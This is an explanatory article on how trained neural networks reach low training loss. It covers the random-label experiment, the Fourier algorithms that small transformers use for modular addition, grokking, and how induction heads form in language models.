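# Mechanistic explanations of why trained neural networks reach low training loss

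## Training loss and the three questions about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a stretch of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation, for example replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each word that might come next. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and they vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

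Training starts from random weights and adjusts them automatically until the network makes few errors on a collection of examples, the training data. The training loss is the average error score on those examples. Modern networks reach a low training loss quite reliably, but researchers cannot tell from a low loss what the network computes to achieve it. They have to work that out afterwards from the weights or from the course of training.

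### Loss and gradient descent

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. The task is an objective L(θ), the loss, which scores the function on the data.

A language model's data is text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its task is to predict each token from those before it. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The cross-entropy loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next.

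The loss on a token is zero if the network gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. For example, if the correct tokens in a four-token passage got probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, their losses are 4.61, 0.69, 0.11 and 1.39, and the average is 1.70. More than two thirds of the total comes from the first token, which the network predicted badly. If further training raises that token's probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the average drops to 0.72.

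A different network that gave all four tokens a probability of 0.487 would also score 0.72. The average hides the difference between the two networks, and it does the same over a whole training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden conceptual advances happen frequently during training, but the loss curve looks smooth because it collapses all variation into a single number.

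Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The gradient, written ∇L, lists for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Each step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. This is −0.99 when p is 0.01, −0.5 when p is 0.5, and close to 0 when p is close to 1, so the worst predictions have the largest effect on the weights. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which makes the procedure *stochastic* gradient descent. The rule changes the weights to lower the loss and does not favor one kind of computation over another.

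The best-known recent figures are for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These are strictly losses on new data, because they were measured on internal code held out from training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these data to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Neither the OpenAI nor the METR publication identifies the mechanisms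 inside the models that produce the better predictions.

### What a low loss leaves open

Three separate questions remain once a network has reached a low training loss. What computation do the final weights perform to achieve that loss? Why did gradient descent reach those weights rather than one of the many other settings with equally low loss? And if the network also performs well on new data, why does it?

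A network generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers estimate how well it does this by testing it on examples that they keep out of training, called the test set. They call the difference between the training error and the test error the generalisation error.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though they are easy to confuse because all the answers seem favorable when a network is successful. Someone could read an exact rule out of a network's weights without knowing why training produced that rule. A mathematician could prove that gradient descent must drive the loss to zero on some class of networks without learning what any of them computes. Implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others even though the loss does not require it, may partly explain why training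 produces the weights it does. Even a full account of that tendency would not describe any particular network.

### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration that low training loss needs explaining. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary labelled photographs, then trained the same classifiers on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. A photograph of a horse might be labelled "truck" throughout training. The labels in the copy have no relation to the images, so there is no rule to learn, and a network can lower its loss only by storing, in some form, which label belongs to which image.

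They used two standard collections: CIFAR10, with 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Between the true and the random labels they changed neither the network nor the optimiser nor any training setting. These are the results for versions of a network called Inception:

| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
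|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR10, networks trained on true labels and on random labels reach the same training accuracy, but only the former are useful for classifying new images. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stall or slow down substantially. The networks also fitted images of pure random noise, and started to converge on them sooner than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images resemble each other less than real images of the same class do.

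Another version of the experiment corrupted each label with a fixed probability, set anywhere from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but as corruption increased, test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So a single network can both learn the real pattern that remains and memorize the exceptions.

Explicit regularisers, which are additions to training that discourage complicated solutions, can hinder memorising, but they do not seem to be the main reason why networks generalise. One example is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. On true CIFAR10 labels, Inception scored 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% without either, a modest drop. On random ImageNet labels, training with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during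 training) still reached 91.18% training accuracy. However, AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR10 labels when weight decay was used.

The result was a problem for statistical learning theory, which had explained generalisation by the limited richness of the class of functions a model can represent. Rademacher complexity, one measure of richness, is how well the best function in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average. A class that can match all of them scores about 1, the maximum, and the theory then guarantees nothing about test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if training in effect confined these networks to simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high. It was low, yet the same networks generalise on natural data.

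The 2016 experiment shows that the same architecture and optimiser can reach near-zero training loss with weights that generalise or with weights that do not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that whatever makes the loss easy to reduce must differ from whatever makes a network generalise. The experiment does not show that a network trained on true labels merely memorises, and a test accuracy of 85.75% would be hard to explain if it did. A network trained on random labels also has some structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the main directions of variation in such a network's weights line up with those in the images, and that this alignment can help when the network later trains on fresh images.

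### A memorising solution in three units

A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that gives low training loss by storing individual examples instead of a rule that covers them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that such solutions exist even for small networks, because a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct examples, each a list of d numbers. For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, compared with about 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

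The construction can be done by hand. The first d weights reduce each example to a single number s, and they are chosen so that no two examples share the same s. This puts the examples in order along a line. Each example then gets its own unit, which outputs zero until s passes a threshold just below that example's s and increases linearly from there.

Suppose that three examples land at s = 1, 2 and 3, with the arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1, and that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The network's output is

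w₁·max(s − 0.5, 0) + w₂·max(s − 1.5, 0) + w₃·max(s − 2.5, 0)

At s = 1 only the first unit is active, so 0.5·w₁ must equal 1, which gives w₁ = 2. At s = 2 the first unit contributes 3 where the label is 0, and w₂ = −6 cancels it. At s = 3 the first two units together give −4, and w₃ = 10 brings the output up to 1. The training error is now exactly zero. A new example at s = 4 gets an output of 7, though every training label was 0 or 1.

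The proof shows that weights like these exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The networks that memorised CIFAR10 may well have stored its labels quite differently.

### Features, circuits and ablation

It is easy to see what each part of a three-unit network does, but working this out for a network with millions or billions of weights is the subject of a research field called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's weights as implementing an algorithm, with different parts carrying out different steps. To recover the algorithm, researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the hypothesis fails, they revise it or split the network differently.

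Splitting a network into parts is hard because many single neurons, each of which supplies one number in a layer's activations, respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field therefore works with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the pattern grows stronger as the property becomes more marked. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit in an image classifier might combine a feature for wheels and a feature for windows, and raise the score for "car" when both are in the right positions.

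Researchers often test such hypotheses by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity and measuring how much performance depends on it. In the small network above, deleting the third unit changes the output for the third example from 1 to −4 and leaves the other two outputs unchanged, as expected of a unit that stores a single example. Deleting the first unit makes all three outputs wrong, but this does not show that the unit holds a general rule. Its weight was set to fit one example, and the later units compensate for its side effects. Ablation measures how much the rest of the network relies on a part, but identifying what the part does requires other evidence.

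According to Sharkey and colleagues, a basic hypothesis behind this work is that generalisation comes from shared computation, in which the same parts of a network do the same job for many inputs. A memorising solution like the one above has a separate correction for each training example and none for new ones. If the hypothesis is right, finding out what a network computes should also help explain why it works on new data. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. Mechanistic estimates, which deduce a network's performance from its weights, are an attempt to make such predictions quantitative.

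### Describing a mechanism and explaining how it arose

A description of a mechanism covers what the finished weights do, regardless of how they were found. The weights 2, −6 and 10 came from solving three equations in order, but the same description would apply if gradient descent had found them. Conversely, in the random-label experiment the training procedure was identical, but the resulting computations had to differ.

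Explaining how a mechanism arose means showing why training on this data, from a random start, led to these weights and not to others that fit equally well. The update rule determines every step, but it does not by itself explain this outcome. Simon and colleagues observe that the learning process is fully visible, since researchers can record each weight, gradient and loss value during training. They see complexity as the obstacle, because an enormous number of weights change at once and affect one another.

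They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they compare learning mechanics, the theory of training they hope for, to physics. Learning mechanics would mostly predict coarse aggregate quantities, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. It might predict a loss curve accurately without identifying any circuit in the network that produced it.

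## How a small network computes modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock face has modulus 12, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus P, a + b equals the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by P. Small networks trained on this task are the best-known case in which researchers have found a trained network's algorithm by examining its internals.

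A network could answer all P × P possible questions by storing a table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that a small set of waves, shared by all the entries, can represent the whole table. A network that uses these waves will also give correct answers for entries missing from its training data.

### The network and its delayed generalisation

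*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then brings information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on a and b. The next layer has 512 neurons, each of which replaces negative inputs with zero. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into scores.

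The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 steps, each on the full training set, with weight decay to shrink the weights. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also on small algorithmic tasks.

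In the random-label experiment, the same network memorised or generalised depending on its labels. A network trained on modular addition does both in a single run on fixed data. The training loss is already low when the network has only memorised its examples, and it stays low while a general rule replaces the memorised answers.

### The Fourier algorithm

The rule that Nanda and colleagues found turns addition into rotation. Each number a from 0 to P − 1 sits on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times counting from 0 to P goes around the circle. Adding b means rotating by a further wb. Because full turns don't change the position, sums that differ by P land on the same point, as modular addition requires.

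The network represents each number by the coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which it reads from the embedding matrix. It then combines the coordinates of a and b through two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum. To score a candidate answer c, the network compares them with the coordinates of c:

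cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds the results.

### A worked example with modulus 7

For example, 5 + 4 equals 2 with modulus 7. At frequency 1, the number 5 has coordinates (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 has (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The resulting point, (−0.223, 0.975), is the position of 2 on the circle.

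The table shows each candidate's score at each frequency, and the totals when the network adds scores from different frequencies. There are three different frequencies, because 4, 5 and 6 produce the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
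| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The correct answer has the highest score in every column. Its margin over the best wrong answer is 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. The margin grows faster than the number of frequencies because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. At frequency 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3, the neighbours of 2 on the circle. Those two answers score below zero at frequency 2, where the highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6.

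A wider margin means a lower loss. After the softmax, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.31 with one frequency and 0.85 with three, so the cross-entropy loss drops from 1.18 to 0.17. Larger weights lower the loss further. If the weights multiply all three waves by 5, the loss is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A single wave would need a factor of about 44 to reach the same loss.

With modulus 113, a single frequency barely distinguishes the correct answer from some wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, at which a candidate 8 places away from the correct answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so when the two waves are added, its total is about 0.01, against 2 for the correct answer.

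### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

To check whether the trained network works this way, the researchers applied a Fourier transform to its weights. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. With modulus 113 there are 56 frequencies. The embedding matrix contained significant amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the key frequencies. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The norm of the remainder was less than 0.55% of the norm of all these weights.

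Periodic weights alone do not prove that the network uses the identities; the neurons must also compute the products that appear in them. In the direction that feeds the cosine pattern of frequency 14, the neurons' combined activity was roughly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the identity requires. In each of the ten directions, a single term in cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A sum of five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's over 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

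Ablations then tested whether the network depends on this structure. The figures are losses on the test pairs:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

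Equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. Keeping only those directions halves the full network's loss. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance alone would be, because it shows that the proposed mechanism is enough on its own and that the activity outside it slightly harms performance.

In four more networks, trained from different random starts, removing the key frequencies again raised the loss, to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it. The key frequencies differed from network to network, and these four networks had three or four of them instead of five.

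### The circuit grows before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for its beginnings earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a progress measure as a number computed from a network's internals that changes continuously while a mechanism forms, so it can track the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. The researchers built two such measures from their ablations.

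The *restricted loss* is the loss computed from only the key frequencies in the scores. It falls as the Fourier circuit improves. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after the key frequencies are deleted. Stored answers should be spread over all frequencies, so this deletion raises the loss only a little in a network that memorises, but a lot in one that relies on the Fourier circuit.

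Up to about step 1,400, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss as the network memorised. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network shifted from stored answers to the Fourier circuit. The test loss dropped suddenly only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply. By then the circuit was in place, and the network was losing the memorised material that had been interfering with it. The researchers attribute this loss of memorised material to weight decay, and later experiments have examined the part weight decay plays in the delay.

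The researchers defined both measures with hindsight, because they took the key frequencies from the finished network. They report broadly similar curves from a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proposes measuring the share of the variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on a + b, which does not require the key frequencies. It still requires knowing which quantity matters, which is obvious here but seldom would be in a language model. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

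### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described so far the Clock, and argues that very similar networks compute the answer differently. It compares a standard transformer with one whose attention is constant, both trained on addition modulo 59. Standard attention can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, as the identities require, whereas constant attention can only add the two embeddings.

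Adding them leads to what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. The network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite "slices" the midpoint falls in. The midpoint may be close to the centre, however, and this weakens every score:

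score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With modulus 7, both 1 + 1 and 6 + 3 give 2. At frequency 1, the Clock margin is 0.38 for both sums. The Pizza margin is 0.38 for 1 + 1 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other. At frequency 2, 6 and 3 lie much closer together, and the weakening factor is 0.90 instead of 0.22. A second frequency therefore compensates for the small Pizza margin at the first.

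Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. It was 99% in their constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the standard one. When they cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also built networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention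 to switch.

How do neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero produce the waves that either formula needs? Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had checked what comes out of the neuron layer without deriving how it gets there. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, meaning a shift along the circle, and its output weights have a phase twice as large. Leaving aside the weakening factor, the sum over all neurons of one frequency then approximates an integral over φ:

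∫ max(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), 0) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles' total area was within 3 to 5% of the exact integral. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same doubling of phases in two-layer networks and compare the sum to a majority vote. The phases within each frequency are spread evenly, so the errors of single neurons largely cancel.

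### One algorithm or two

The division between Clock and Pizza networks is less clean than it first looked. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted the scores of their supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance rather than 86%. This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds to the correct score just when a and b lie opposite each other. The main wave follows the Pizza formula, but adding the weaker one brings the total close to the Clock formula.

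*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) goes further and claims that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem, a classical result about whole numbers, lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

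A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the network cannot use exact clues of this kind. According to McCracken and colleagues, its neurons use approximate ones. A neuron is active for a set of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle, including the correct one. Neurons of other frequencies are active for different sets, and only the correct answer is in all of them.

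McCracken and colleagues prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, the number a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies give an even chance of a margin above 0.4 with modulus 113, and ten give an even chance of a margin above 1 with a modulus a thousand times larger. When they varied the modulus, the number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, as the account predicts. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks also tended to use the frequencies that give exact clues.

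In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to the neurons in Zhong and colleagues' original Clock and Pizza networks. In both, the inputs for one frequency formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle that a pure Clock would produce. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found that the two designs produced very similar distributions of phases, and that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures could always tell them apart.

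The two sides disagree partly because they examine different parts of the network. The geometry of the neurons' inputs is evidence against two separate algorithms, since even the standard transformer starts with something close to a Pizza. But the final scores do vary between networks in how much they depend on a − b, and distance irrelevance is a more informative test of this than fit to a formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that on artificial scores of a pure type, each algorithm's formula explains 81% of the variance of the other's, so a good fit to one formula is weak evidence for that algorithm. In that study's trained networks, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, so scores of almost pure Clock form do occur.

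The unified account is probably right that these networks share a strategy, but it covers them all partly by leaving out detail. It cannot be used to predict whether a network will have a smaller margin on 6 + 3 than on 1 + 1. Predicting the loss on particular pairs still requires the more detailed formulas.

### How far the explanation reaches

For these networks, this work almost completely answers the first of the three questions about low training loss. The loss is low because several waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere, and the weights are large enough to turn the resulting margin into near certainty. The work also answers much of the third question, because the identities hold for every a and b, including pairs outside the training data. The modulus is small, so the researchers were able to check all the pairs, and did.

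The finished algorithm does not explain why training settled on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nothing in it favours them, and other random starts led to other frequencies. In one of several attempts to derive the Fourier solution from gradient descent, He and colleagues trace each neuron's frequency to whichever is strongest and best aligned in that neuron at the start. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

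It is also uncertain how often networks are this orderly. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) likewise calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves and still reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

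Similar circuits also appear in networks trained on more complex tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) found one in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task, where the input to one neuron almost perfectly matched the theoretical wave. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They traced its additions to 28 neurons in one layer, which it uses both for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Addition is a favourable case because researchers knew the rule before they looked for it. A language model lowers its loss mostly by predicting ordinary text, and nobody can write down the correct algorithm for that in advance.

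## Circuits that form in language models as loss falls

A language model lowers its loss by exploiting regularities in text, and one of the simplest is repetition. For example, a name that has appeared once in a story will probably appear again. The induction circuit, which exploits repetition, is among the best-studied mechanisms in language models. It forms early in training, at the same time as a visible drop in the loss.

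### How the induction circuit works

Transformers use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. It then copies a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the current one.

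An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs" (and that each word is one token). The circuit then works in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies to each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before.
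2. In a later layer, the *induction head* forms a query from the current token, "Mrs". The query matches keys that contain "preceded by Mrs", so most of the weight goes to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises that token's score as the next word.

The same weights do this for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen, so the circuit implements a general rule rather than storing common phrases.

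### How much the circuit lowers the loss

Suppose 15% of the tokens in a text follow a token that has occurred before. The earlier continuation repeats in two thirds of these cases (10% of all tokens), and a different token follows in the other third (5%). Without the circuit, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.05. With it, the model puts half its probability on the earlier continuation and halves its other estimates.

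When the text repeats itself, the correct token's probability rises to 0.525 and its loss falls from 3.00 to 0.64. When the text does not, the probability halves and the loss rises by ln 2, or 0.69. The average loss changes by

−0.10 × 2.35 + 0.05 × 0.69 = −0.20

A reduction of 0.20 is large for a single mechanism. With these numbers, the circuit lowers the loss whenever more than about 23% of recurring tokens have the same continuation as before.

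*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) shows both effects in a real model by comparing its predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. The loss fell for the last part of "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and rose for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

### The bump in the loss curve

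Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from having more preceding text, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models, which cannot build the circuit because it needs two heads in sequence, showed none of these changes.

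This timing could be a coincidence, or the circuit and the improvement could have a common cause. The researchers therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets each head's mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough to form the circuit. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The improvement therefore shifted along with the circuit, as expected if the circuit produces in-context learning.

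Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models that consist only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In-context learning also fell in small models that have layers of neurons as well, but the researchers considered this weaker evidence that induction heads account for most of it, because neurons and heads may interact. They had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that models may learn at this point how to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow other circuits to form at the same time.

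### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated the abrupt drop in loss by intervening during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labeled images of handwritten characters followed by a repeat of one image, whose label the network had to predict. They drew new labels at random for each sequence, so memorizing them did not help. The loss first stalled at ln 2, where the network gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero.

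They then *clamped* parts of the circuit, meaning they supplied the correct activations for those parts from the first step of training and left gradient descent to learn the rest. When the network had to learn only to copy the label, the loss fell in a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. Clamping only the previous-token head shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000, but it remained abrupt. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output.

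A toy model shows why this produces a sudden drop. It represents the parts as three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and its loss, ½(1 − abc)², is zero when their product is 1. The size of the loss's slope with respect to a is (1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c already have their final value of 1, the slope is 0.9, or 90 times as steep. Increasing one number barely lowers the loss while the other two are small, so all three grow slowly at first and then speed one another up.

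The same breakdown explains how the data affects the timing. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of image, only the matching took longer to learn, and when they used more labels, only the copying did. Each change delayed the drop in the full network's loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a similar account of another small transformer, whose training it describes with 19 numbers. Three of them, which together form an induction head, drive the drop in loss. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed slightly faster.

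Singh and colleagues also found that ordinary ablations can mislead. The second layer had eight heads, most of which became induction heads. Accuracy was still about 98% when they removed the strongest head, and also when they instead removed all the others. From either result alone, someone might conclude that the removed heads had contributed almost nothing.

### Other heads in larger models

The term "in-context learning" is often used in a different sense from Olsson and colleagues', to mean completing a new example of a task after seeing several worked ones, such as words paired with their opposites. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Adding that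 output while a model processes a prompt with scrambled examples can make it perform the task anyway.

Some attention heads behave as both induction heads and function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind while preserving the strongest heads of the other. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on 19 language tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did.

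The result was different for the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore remain the better candidate for explaining this part of the fall in loss, and function vector heads for explaining how models perform new tasks from examples. However, in the smallest models, removing either kind of head reduced the loss difference little more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings. Part of the reason may be that these ablations left heads that do both jobs intact.

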